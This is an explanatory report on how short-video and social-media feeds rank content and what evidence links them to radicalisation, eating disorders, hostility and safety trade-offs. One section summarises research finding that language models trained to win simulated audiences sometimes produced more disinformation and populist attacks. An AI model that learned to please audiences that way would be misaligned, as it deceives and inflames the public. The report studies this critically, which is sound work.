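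TikTok called the Post's method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how its system works. One weakness is that the Post didn't choose at random which videos people watched. A person who finishes a video about depression may be in the mood for more, and how she responds to the next few will also affect the 50 that follow, so some of the apparent stickiness could come from the viewer. That explanation is less convincing for people who say they are trying to stop seeing the subject.

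### Bots that copy real people

A viewing history shows what someone watched, but not what they would have watched if they had behaved differently. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this by making several bot copies of each viewer. They selected 125 YouTube histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. They chose mostly histories that leaned to the far right, because such viewers made up only about 1% of the sample and a random selection would have included almost none.

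Four bots with fresh accounts each watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar, and the last took a random video from the homepage.

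The bots that relied on recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos in the viewing history. The researchers estimate that 30 extra far-right videos in the first half of the history would widen the gap by roughly 0.06 to 0.09, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. A similar experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

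The same design helps explain runs of far-right viewing. Earlier research found that people who watch several far-right videos in a row go on to watch more of them. Bots that had watched the same run and then followed YouTube's recommendations mostly moved towards milder videos. The run therefore seems to have marked a change in what the person wanted, rather than a short burst of interest to which YouTube overreacted.

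In another experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to videos a centrist viewer had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of these. A few far-right videos still appeared on the homepage after 90, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for accounts with a longer far-right history.

This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not, on average, leading far-right viewers to more extreme videos than they were already watching. It doesn't show what those viewers would have watched without a recommender. The real histories include videos people found through recommendations, and years of earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes the bots copied. The results also apply only to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and said it had cut watch time on borderline content and harmful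 misinformation by 50–70%.

The result is even harder to apply to short video. On YouTube's main site, people can subscribe to a far-right channel and keep watching it, whatever the sidebar recommends. TikTok users can also follow an account and watch its videos in a separate Following feed, but the app opens on the For You feed, where the recommender picks every clip. A recommender that gives people milder videos than they want would therefore have more effect on what they watch on TikTok, at least for those who stay on the For You feed.

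### The amplification paradox

Some bot audits of YouTube have found that following its recommendations leads towards more extreme videos, but records of real browsing show that people mostly reach such videos in other ways, such as links on other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, ask why, if the algorithm favours extreme content, it doesn't drive people to watch it.

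One simulation has 600 users and 600 videos on five political topics, from far left to far right. Moderate videos have some utility (value to the user) for many users, while far-right ones have high utility for a few and almost none for the rest. The recommender, which has no information about politics, finds the ten users whose histories are most similar to a given user's and suggests 20 videos that those ten have watched.

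In the first simulation, users picked at random from the suggestions, as a simple audit bot does. Wherever they started, they saw more and more far-left and far-right videos. Those who started with one far-right video saw the far-right share of their suggestions rise from about 13% to about 17% over 20 rounds. That is a modest rise, given that far-right videos made up 12.5% of the catalogue.

In the second simulation, users were more likely to pick videos they valued. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the results with what each user would have picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender:

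expected share of a topic = utility to the user of all videos on that topic ÷ utility to the user of all videos

The study counted a topic as amplified only if users watched more of it than they would have chosen for themselves. For example, if a user would have chosen left-wing videos 25% of the time but watched them 50% of the time, the system amplified left-wing videos. On average, users watched fewer far-left and far-right videos than they would have chosen. Centrist users rarely received any, and users who wanted such videos received too few, which would give them a reason to subscribe to channels or look on other sites.

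A bot that accepts every recommendation can drift towards extreme videos on a platform where hardly any real user does. This result depends on how few people want the videos, not on their being extreme, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say that videos about Japanese carpentry might behave in the same way. They present the model, which they tested with a single set of values, as a possible explanation rather than a realistic picture of YouTube.

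Two of the model's assumptions matter for short video. It assumes that users choose from 20 suggestions, whereas a TikTok viewer sees part of a clip before she can reject it, as the audit bot does. But unlike the bot, she can swipe away at once, which signals to the system not to send more. The model also assumes that preferences never change, so it can't be used to test the fear that people acquire a taste for extreme videos by watching them.

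### Does watching change people?

The most direct test of that fear on video found little effect. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans. In three of them, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four. Some people got balanced menus, with two videos on each side of the issue, while others got menus in which three of the four videos agreed with the one they had just seen.

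The slanted menus changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than they did with balanced menus, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. People's own leanings had a smaller effect. In every group, people watched videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than if they had chosen at random.

Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and found that they barely moved. Each experiment could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04, and most differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions were in one minimum-wage experiment, where slanted menus made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

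The fourth experiment comes closest to a short-video feed, because people could not choose what came next. Liu and colleagues compare it to autoplay and Shorts. They showed 1,032 people a series of videos about the minimum wage that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalating series had no detectable extra effect on anyone's opinions, although moderates shifted a little towards whichever side they watched.

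The result from Liu and colleagues counts against the claim that a slanted feed quickly radicalises ordinary viewers. It is much weaker evidence about habitual use, because the average session in the study lasted 23 minutes and the typical TikTok user spends about four times as long in the app every day. An effect too small to detect after one session might fade by the next day or build up over a year. Liu and colleagues also chose well-known issues on which many people have settled views, and they note that opinions on less familiar subjects could be easier to change.

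Longer experiments on X did find changes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Nearly 5,000 Americans took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*. Nature Asia reports that users who switched to the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative policy priorities and became more likely to follow conservative activists, while switching from it to the chronological feed had little effect. Switching it off probably had little effect because people kept following the activists afterwards.

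In another experiment on X, researchers moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds. Users felt colder towards the other side when they saw more of these posts and warmer when they saw fewer. The change was about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that usually runs from 0 to 100, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain. On Facebook and Instagram, replacing the ranked feed had no significant effect on such feelings over periods of up to three months. Feeds can evidently shift political attitudes somewhat, at least on X. But a change in policy priorities or a two-degree drop in warmth falls far short of radicalisation, and nobody has run an experiment of this kind on a short-video feed.

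### When a few people see most of it

Personalisation can make a platform look safer on average while greatly increasing some viewers' exposure to harmful content. Suppose self-harm clips would make up 0.5% of everyone's feed without personalisation. With it, they make up 0.2% of the feed for 99 people in 100 and 20% for the remaining person. Average exposure falls by a fifth, to about 0.4%, but at 290 clips a day, one person in 100 now sees 58 self-harm clips daily instead of one or two. One per cent of TikTok's users in the European Union is about 1.9 million people.

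In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders, most of them with anorexia, and 49 people without. Those with eating disorders received 146% more videos about appearance, 335% more about dieting and 142% more about exercise, according to figures quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*. They also received more videos that promote eating disorders.

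Griffiths and colleagues compared people who already differed, so the gap could reflect what each group chose to watch. A review article, *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, notes that the gap did not depend on which videos people liked. That rules out likes as the explanation, but people with anorexia may linger on dieting videos without pressing a button. Even if the system is only responding to their attention, calling that a preference is questionable, because preoccupation with food and weight is part of the illness.

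In a similar case from the Post's interviews, Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, stopped using TikTok for a time because it kept showing her videos about the symptoms that her therapist was teaching her not to dwell on. She said that pressing "Not interested" no longer seemed to work. Her behaviour may have looked like interest in the videos, but she was trying to avoid them.

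There is less evidence about whether such videos make people ill. *#ForYou*, a 2024 study of 273 women aged 18 to 28, examined how pro-anorexia TikTok videos affect body image. The researchers concluded that exposure could raise the risk of an eating disorder, The Independent reported. Their questionnaires about eating behaviour and body image can pick up warning signs but can't show that a video caused anyone's illness. A feed concentrated on one subject can also help people. Researchers who interviewed 31 British adults with past or current eating disorders heard that TikTok and Instagram repeatedly steered them towards harmful diet content, but also that they found support and recovery videos there, according to Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*.

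Experiments on the general public would probably miss harm of this kind. If one participant in 100 moved by 0.3 on Liu and colleagues' opinion scale, which would be a very large change, the average would move by 0.003, far below what their experiments could detect. They say they can't rule out effects on a small, susceptible group. Recruiting only vulnerable people would make such effects easier to detect, but it would raise ethical problems. Liu and colleagues avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism because of the risk to ordinary adults, and showing pro-anorexia videos to teenagers with anorexia would be much harder to justify. Researchers could more safely remove such videos from some volunteers' feeds and compare those volunteers with the rest.

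## How do companies, creators and generative AI respond to what the feed rewards?

Most of the tests described so far treat the ranking formula and the stock of videos as fixed, but both change over months and years. Companies tend to keep the changes that raise usage, and creators make more of whatever the feed has been spreading. Generative AI lets creators do this faster and much more cheaply.

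### What a safety change costs a company

Companies rank feeds by engagement because doing so improves their own metrics. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that, in experiments, engagement-ranked feeds consistently produce substantially higher long-run retention and time spent than unranked ones. Individual teams often have short-run engagement targets too, so a team that wants to demote some kind of post may have to argue for lowering a number its colleagues are trying to raise.

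Facebook repeatedly refused such trades, according to Jeff Horwitz, the reporter behind the Wall Street Journal's "Facebook Files" series of 2021. He said in Harvard Magazine's *Facebook's Failures* (2024) that giving up 0.1% of daily usage for, say, a 30% cut in misinformation was "dead on arrival". These figures seem to illustrate the scale of the trades rather than describe a particular decision, though Horwitz insisted that the company really did make such choices. A 0.1% loss looks bigger from inside a company, because on a service with 2 billion daily users it is 2 million people. Kuaishou counts a 0.1% gain in time spent as a significant result.

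Optimising for a different kind of engagement doesn't necessarily help. In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts that prompted "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family, over passive viewing. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. A post that started an argument could therefore easily outscore one that people only liked.

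According to Facebook's own researchers, one Polish party's social media team estimated that Facebook's ranking change had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from half to 80%. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the change, which is true but doesn't answer the complaint that parties had changed what they posted.

The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who claimed that the company promotes hate to make money, as Euronews reported in *Facebook promotes hate to make money, whistleblower claims* (2021). She gave US financial regulators eight disclosures, each with a large stack of internal posts, memos and emails, according to Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*. The documents on the 2018 change support the narrower claim that staff knew about the side effects of rewarding interaction. They do not show that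 anyone set out to promote hate.

### What insiders told the BBC

Meta launched Instagram Reels in 2020 to compete with TikTok. In March 2026, the BBC reported allegations from more than a dozen insiders that social media companies had traded safety for engagement as short videos became dominant. TahawulTech's *Social media platforms allegedly trade safety for engagement* reports that Matt Motyl, a former Meta researcher, said Reels launched without adequate safeguards. Research reportedly found more bullying, harassment and hate speech in comments on Reels than on Instagram's main feed. The BBC put the difference at 75% for bullying and harassment.

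That figure describes comments, not videos, and it compares two different settings. Reels come largely from strangers, and people may be ruder to strangers however the videos are ranked. The finding still matters for ranking, because a formula that rewards comments counts abusive ones in a clip's favour.

The most serious allegation comes from a single source, a former Meta engineer, who said that managers told teams to allow more borderline material, including misogyny and conspiracy theories, into Facebook and Instagram feeds while the company tried to catch up with TikTok. The explanation staff heard was "because the stock price is down". If this is right, Meta loosened the kind of demotion that Zuckerberg had proposed in 2018.

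Meta answered: "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong." The engineer's account and this denial could both be true, because a company can relax a demotion without intending to amplify the posts, and the ranking system will still promote them if people react to them. The broader claim that engagement ranking rewards negativity has firmer support than the engineer's story, since the BBC obtained an internal Facebook study that makes the same point about outrage.

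A member of TikTok's trust and safety team said that moderators sometimes put complaints from political figures ahead of cases involving harmful content featuring children, to "maintain a strong relationship" with those figures and avoid regulation. TikTok denies the allegations, which concern how moderators prioritised their work rather than how the feed ranks videos.

Witnesses have since made similar arguments under oath. In August 2026, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar testified in a trial in Oakland, California, that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety, as Ruwitch reported in *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). In a separate case brought by Tennessee, the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm told the jury that protecting children also protects the company's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram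 Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. These accounts are at least partly compatible. A safety measure can reduce viewing time this month and still increase profits later if it keeps users and advertisers from leaving, though a team with a short-term target has little reason to wait for that gain.

Lawsuits in California have also made embarrassing internal documents public, as The Markup reported in *'We're basically pushers'* (2026). The damaging remark in that headline is evidence of how staff saw their product, but not of which videos it promoted.

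Companies can also change what competes in the feed by rewriting their rules. Meta relaxed its policy on hateful conduct in January 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reports that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025 (covered in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Weaker moderation could produce such a rise without any change in ranking.

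### Creators follow the views

Motyl said that Meta's algorithms create a "path that maximises profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". Creators have financial reasons to take this path. Since 2023, YouTube has pooled advertising money from Shorts and shared part of it among creators according to their views. A view counts the same whether the viewer loves or hates the clip. Creators also respond to details of the pay rules. TikTok's 2024 programme rewards only videos longer than a minute, which gives a creator with a 40-second idea a reason to stretch it.

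The supply of videos can shift toward what the feed rewards without anyone planning it. Suppose creators never change their style, but those who get few views give up after a year. The remaining creators will be those whose style suited the ranking formula, and newcomers will copy them.

Some creators deliberately post material to make people angry, which is known as rage bait. According to Stanford University's *Why we can't stop clicking on rage bait* (2025), being offensive earns them clicks and comments. Oxford University Press made "rage bait" its word of the year for 2025, after use of the phrase tripled in 12 months. This shows that many people now recognise the tactic, but it doesn't measure how common the tactic is.

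The best measurements come from Twitter, where the psychologists William Brady and Molly Crockett led a 2021 study of 12.7 million tweets by more than 7,300 users. People who received more likes and retweets when they expressed outrage were more likely to express it in later posts, according to Ideapod's *Psychologists are warning that algorithmic feeds are training people to mistake outrage*. This is a correlation over time. During a scandal, people may get angrier and also reward each other's anger more, without either causing the other. Most of the users also did not make a living from their posts, and creators who do might respond more strongly.

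There is some experimental evidence that what people see affects what they post. In the browser-extension experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who had toxic posts hidden from them posted less toxic material themselves. That result concerns imitation and provocation rather than pay.

Platforms' money reaches extreme creators. An Australian investigation found that Meta's payment programme had sent money to far-right activists, conspiracy promoters and pages associated with white supremacy, as קאהאן reported in *תחקיר חושף* (2026) for the Israeli news site ynet. In *Ad industry must stop funding hate, whistleblowers warn*, Breese (2026) cites another report, which found that YouTube makes millions from hate speech, and speaks to advertising insiders who accepted part of the blame. These findings show that payment checks failed, but not that the money led anyone to make more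 extreme videos, since committed racists post without being paid. To test that, researchers would need to compare the videos creators made before and after the payments began, ideally with those of similar creators who were never paid.

Measures of amplification can become misleading when creators adapt to what the feed rewards. Suppose hostile clips make up 0.5% of uploads and 2% of a feed, so the recommender quadruples their share. Creators notice that these clips do well and make more of them, and hostile clips rise to 2% of uploads and 4% of the feed. The amplification ratio has fallen from four to two, but viewers now see twice as many hostile clips.

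### Training a language model to win an audience

Human creators take time to learn what an audience rewards. A language model can do it in one round of training, and El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, examined what else it learns along the way. Their experiment covered sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The social media version worked like this:

1. A model reads a news article and writes two posts about it, reasoning before each one.
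2. Twenty simulated readers comment on both posts and pick one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini plays all 20, using a different biography for each.
3. The researchers keep the post that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discard the other.
4. They train the model to make the kept text more likely. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the readers' comments.

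El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each on 1,024 articles, tested it on another 1,024, and instructed it to stay truthful. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the smaller models' posts for disinformation.

Qwen trained with text feedback beat the untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons, 7.5 percentage points above an even split. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. Llama's disinformation share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, while its win rate rose by 2.4 points. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with readers whom they described only by demographic facts such as age, education and income.

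| Model and training | Simulated readers | Gain in win rate (points) | Relative change in disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred posts only | Biographies | +5.4 | +139% |
| Qwen, text feedback | Biographies | +7.5 | +189% |
| Llama, preferred posts only | Biographies | +2.8 | −15% |
| Llama, text feedback | Biographies | +2.4 | −29% |
| Qwen, preferred posts only | Demographics | +2.4 | −12% |
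| Qwen, text feedback | Demographics | +5.7 | +77% |
| Llama, preferred posts only | Demographics | +5.1 | −25% |
| Llama, text feedback | Demographics | +5.8 | −3% |

Training made the posts more popular in all eight cases, but disinformation increased in only three of them. So a model can learn to please an audience with or without picking up false claims. If GPT-4o caught all the false posts, fabrication can't explain most of the gain in popularity even in Qwen's worst case. The extra false posts made up 3.1% of the total, so they would account for only 3.1 of the 7.5 points even if each one had turned a certain loss into a certain win.

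The category is also broad. In El and Zou's example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. Another headline figure, a 16.3% rise in posts encouraging harmful behaviour, amounts to about three more posts in 1,024.

The election results are more consistent and more directly relevant to hostile content. Populist rhetoric increased after training in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. GPT-4o flagged it in 26.7% of Qwen's campaign messages before training and about 30% afterwards. In one case, a message calling a candidate a "defender of our Constitution" became an attack on the "radical progressive left". Nobody had asked for messages that named an enemy, but the simulated voters preferred them.

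A simulated audience is a weak substitute for people on a short-video feed. The simulated readers compare two posts and give reasons, which is closer to answering a survey than to swiping. They also don't get tired or check a claim elsewhere. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could bring outside knowledge and punish fabrication, and that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own style. They tested one result on people, using product descriptions, but did not run the same check on the social media posts. Given pairs of descriptions, participants chose the trained Llama's version 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), almost exactly what the simulation had predicted.

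The measurements also have limits. El and Zou averaged three runs of the disinformation check but did not repeat the training for those runs, so the results can't show whether training again would produce the same outcome. In a validation sample, human judges agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 social media posts. That agreement is respectable, but an error rate of one in ten is large when disinformation appeared in fewer than one in 20 of Qwen's posts.

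Model providers could refuse this sort of training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to attract engagement.

### AI-generated clips in the feed

A creator can copy the selection step in El and Zou's experiment without training a model, by posting many generated clips and making more of whichever ones spread. In December 2025, the Guardian reported that the research group AI Forensics had identified 354 TikTok accounts focused on AI-generated material, whose posts drew 4.5 billion views in about a month. Some of the accounts posted up to 70 times a day. If the appeal of such clips varies randomly and follows a normal distribution, the best of 70 will on average be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who films one clip a day needs more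 than two months to make 70.

Estimates of how much of a feed consists of low-quality AI-generated videos are rough. In late 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and counted 104 such videos among the first 500 Shorts it received, or 21%. This was a single account with no history, so the figure doesn't measure what established users see. Video generators have also improved since then, and the share may now be quite different.

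Some AI-generated clips are extreme. In July 2025, the campaign group Media Matters documented racist videos on TikTok that appeared to come from Google's video generator, Veo 3, including one with more than 14 million views. TikTok said it had removed the accounts, many of them before the report came out. The spread of these videos was a failure of moderation, and generative AI makes such failures more likely because someone who loses an account can produce replacement clips in minutes.

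TikTok and YouTube both require creators to label realistic AI-generated video. TikTok said in November 2025 that it had labelled 1.3 billion videos, and it announced a control that lets users ask for less AI-generated material in their feeds. YouTube excludes mass-produced, repetitive videos from its payment scheme, whether or not AI made them. The payment rule weakens the incentive to post such videos in bulk, and TikTok's control changes the ranking for people who use it. Labelling alone does neither, and the requirement depends on how a video was made rather than what it expresses, so a hateful video filmed on a phone needs no label.

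## Can judgments of good and bad be built into the ranking?

Engineers can make a feed respond to what a video expresses if they can express that quality as a number. The ranking formula already adds up predicted likes, comments and seconds of watching, and engineers can add a term for hatefulness or anything else that software can estimate for each video. Adding the term is easy, but producing reliable estimates for hundreds of thousands of uploads a day is much harder, and somebody has to decide what the estimates should measure.

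### Penalising probable harm

Removing a video or excluding it from recommendation is all-or-nothing, and usually happens before ranking starts. Demotion changes the score itself:

ranking score = engagement score − penalty weight × probability of harm

In the earlier example, the enraging clip scored 4.1 and the tap-fixing tutorial scored 2.7, a gap of 1.4 points. If a classifier puts the probability of harm at 0.3 for the clip and zero for the tutorial, the clip loses 0.3 points for each unit of penalty weight. The weight must therefore exceed 1.4 ÷ 0.3, or about 4.7, to reverse the order. At a weight of 4, the clip still leads by 2.9 to 2.7, but at 5 its score falls to 2.6 and the tutorial ranks first.

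The same penalty protects some viewers less than others. If another viewer finds such clips so engaging that this one scores 6 for engagement, a weight of 5 only lowers its score to 4.5. Demotion is therefore least effective for the people most attracted to hostile clips, unless the weight is so high that it effectively excludes those clips.

The people who write the rules and label the training examples decide what counts as harm. The company decides how much weight the ranking gives to avoiding that harm, and therefore how much engagement it is willing to give up.

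Kuaishou has published detailed results for one harm classifier, KuaiMod, in *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The model checks about 600,000 uploads a day, using each video's frames, title, speech and on-screen text. If the result is still uncertain, it also uses viewers' comments. Kuaishou updates the model daily with a few hundred cases in which its classification conflicted with users' reactions, after human reviewers have decided which was correct.

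In live trials, the company used KuaiMod to judge videos with more than five user reports and stopped promoting those it classed as violations. Reports fell by 24% in Kuaishou's lightweight app and by 19% in a feed called Featured, while daily users and total time spent changed by less than 0.02%. However, the trials measured the effect on engagement of dropping only videos that viewers had already complained about. A hateful clip that reaches only people who enjoy it may never get enough reports to be judged.

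KuaiMod classified 92.4% of a 1,000-video test set correctly, but the set leaves out most borderline content. The acceptable videos had no reports and hardly any dislikes, while the violating ones came from the most reported, most disliked or most harshly criticised uploads. Lu and colleagues also kept only videos on which their annotators agreed.

When violations are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. KuaiMod caught 84.6% of the violating test videos and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the acceptable ones. At those rates, if one upload in 100 broke the rules, there would be more than two false alarms for every violation caught. Checking only the videos that users have reported reduces the problem, but then people have to see a harmful video before the platform stops promoting it.

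ByteDance's newer system describes each video in ordinary language, including what might break a rule and which rule it is, so that human reviewers can check its reasoning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *UNIVID* that it replaced more than 1,000 separate classifiers. In a simulation, missed violations fell from 0.255% to 0.146% of views. The "overkill rate", presumably the share of enforcement decisions made against acceptable videos, fell from 35.4% to 22.3%. These are large improvements, though someone watching 290 clips a day would still see a missed violation every two or three days, and more than a fifth of enforcement decisions would still be wrong.

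Harm labels can be used to personalise recommendations as well as to penalise videos. Kuaishou also fed KuaiMod's verdicts into its personalised recommender as information about each video, and total time spent in the main app rose by 0.063%. Lu and colleagues explain that people differ in what they find harmful, so the system keeps some types of violating video for personalised recommendation and strictly filters those that are illegal or severely harmful. A recommender trained on engagement can use such a label to find the people who will watch a video as well as those who won't.

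### Limiting repetition

A platform can also limit how often a theme appears, usually at the re-ranking step. This suits videos that are harmful only in quantity, because nobody has to judge any single video bad. BTW Media's *TikTok updates its eligibility standards* reports that TikTok considers some subjects, including dieting, extreme fitness and melancholy, fine occasionally but problematic in clusters, and interrupts repetitive runs of them. Tubefilter's *TikTok is cleaning up the For You Page* (2024) described the same subjects as disqualified from the feed, which would be a much stricter rule. According to the change log *Community Guidelines* (2026), TikTok scheduled new rules for 24 September 2026, so the list of subjects may have changed since.

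Replacing the surplus videos with random ones adds variety but may bore the viewer. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends treating variety as a constraint, so that the system picks the set of videos with the highest total score among those that meet the limit. A viewer who has reached her limit of dieting clips might then get a travel video she is likely to enjoy, rather than a random one about lorry repairs.

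The company exercises judgment when it chooses the themes and sets the limit. A 10% cap would still allow 29 dieting clips a day for someone who watches 290, and it would treat a salad recipe and a video praising starvation alike. If the system counts dieting, gym routines and "body checks" as separate themes, together they could make up 30% of a teenager's feed.

### Asking viewers what they think

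Surveys let viewers correct the impression their behaviour gives. Few people answer them, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would answer, then add those predictions to the ranking score.

TikTok asks some users whether a video they have just seen is suitable for the platform. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" then chooses reasons, such as that it is hateful, violent or sexually suggestive. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give the formula that uses the answers:

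final score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each survey answer) + other scores

A negative weight turns a predicted objection into a penalty, as in the worked example. Since some people answer surveys much more often than others, the team counts answers from people who rarely respond more heavily. An answer from someone with a one-in-ten chance of responding counts five times as much as one from someone with a one-in-two chance. After TikTok launched the model, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" survey answers by 2.06%.

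The model predicts only whether this particular viewer will object, so a racist video would get a large penalty in the feed of someone it disgusts and almost none in the feed of a committed racist.

Facebook Reels asks viewers about their interests instead. In January 2026, Meta described a model trained on answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this figure, known as precision, to 63.2%. Meta uses the model's predictions in retrieval as well as in the final score, so videos that the older system would have dropped before ranking can now be ranked.

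In a test on more than 10 million users, engagement rose by 5.2% and low survey ratings fell by 6.84%. Integrity violations, meaning content that breaks Meta's rules, fell by only 0.34%. That small fall is to be expected, because the survey asked how well a video matched the viewer's interests, and someone fascinated by conspiracy theories can truthfully answer that a video about one matches hers a great deal.

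In another Meta survey, people say how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, found that using these answers to predict whether someone came back the next day raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. Using answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78%. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention would therefore drop the second question, even though it comes closer to asking whether the viewer benefited.

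The resulting model boosts videos when it predicts with high confidence that the viewer would expect to return for more, and demotes those it predicts she would reject. However, people can expect to return to something they wish they could give up. In a 14-day trial, reported content fell by 1.36% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%, but Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that so short a trial can't establish long-run value.

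YouTube combines survey answers with behaviour. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for Shorts that first estimates how much of someone's behaviour is predictable from the video's length, the session and the person's general habits. It explains the rest with three hidden quantities: how much the person consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative (valence). Watching depends on consumption, while likes, dislikes and survey answers depend on both active response and valence.

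The ranking score then uses consumption and valence but leaves out active response. Chang and colleagues reason that a tendency to react is evidence of preference only if one knows whether the reaction is positive or negative. This would remove the advantage the enraging clip gets just from provoking a reaction.

Their results also show that how much people watch a video is a poor guide to whether they like it. Videos that people liked and videos that drew explicit negative feedback were 1.7–2.0 standard deviations apart on valence, but liked and disliked videos scored about the same on consumption. In a 14-day trial, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. The company's other safeguard measures stayed level, but Chang and colleagues report no separate measure of harmful content.

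A video can satisfy its viewers and still harm other people. A viewer may laugh at a video that mocks disabled people, press "like", say in a survey that it matches his interests and come back the next day for more. The harm falls on the people it mocks, and nobody surveys them. Ranking by survey answers can reduce viewing that people regret, but it is poorly suited to preventing harm to others. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preference made feeds less hostile overall, but mainly by removing attacks on the reader's own side.

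### Scoring posts for hostility

Language models can judge a post's hostility directly, whether or not its audience enjoys it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one in the experiment on X mentioned earlier, in which hostile posts changed people's feelings by about two degrees (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, *Science*, 2025). The model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

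A browser extension sent each participant's feed to the researchers' server, which reordered the posts before they appeared. In one experiment the treatment group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and in the other the treatment group saw 23% more. After a week, people who saw fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Either result alone would be fairly weak evidence, but together they are more convincing.

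The researchers moved hostile posts down rather than deleting them. Chenyan Jia, one of the team, told Northeastern University that removal might raise "censorship concerns". The researchers still decided what to move down, based on earlier research into threats to democracy.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement when people saw fewer hostile posts. Those people liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, but the study of 1,256 people was too small to rule out a modest loss of engagement. A platform would want a far more precise estimate before adopting the method.

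A later, larger trial ran for six months. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankers around the 2024 US election. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own side and the other side shrank by 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own.

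Two of the five rankers individually had a statistically significant effect. One favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. The other added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. A version of the first that favoured constructive posts without demoting hostile ones had no detectable effect, although the trial couldn't establish a real difference between the two versions.

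Across all five rankers, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A less hostile feed may therefore reduce viewing time, but it doesn't necessarily do so. Participants, mainly those who received added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, also reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers found no effect on well-being or on support for partisan violence.

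Neither trial covered short videos. A platform could score a clip's transcript and frames the same way, and ByteDance already produces suitable descriptions for moderation. But a language model can introduce preferences that its instructions don't include. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) tested models that reordered videos to suit invented viewing histories. The instructions didn't mention politics, yet every model promoted videos that matched the partisan lean of the history and demoted those from the other side. Among videos from the same side, the models did not simply favour the more extreme ones.

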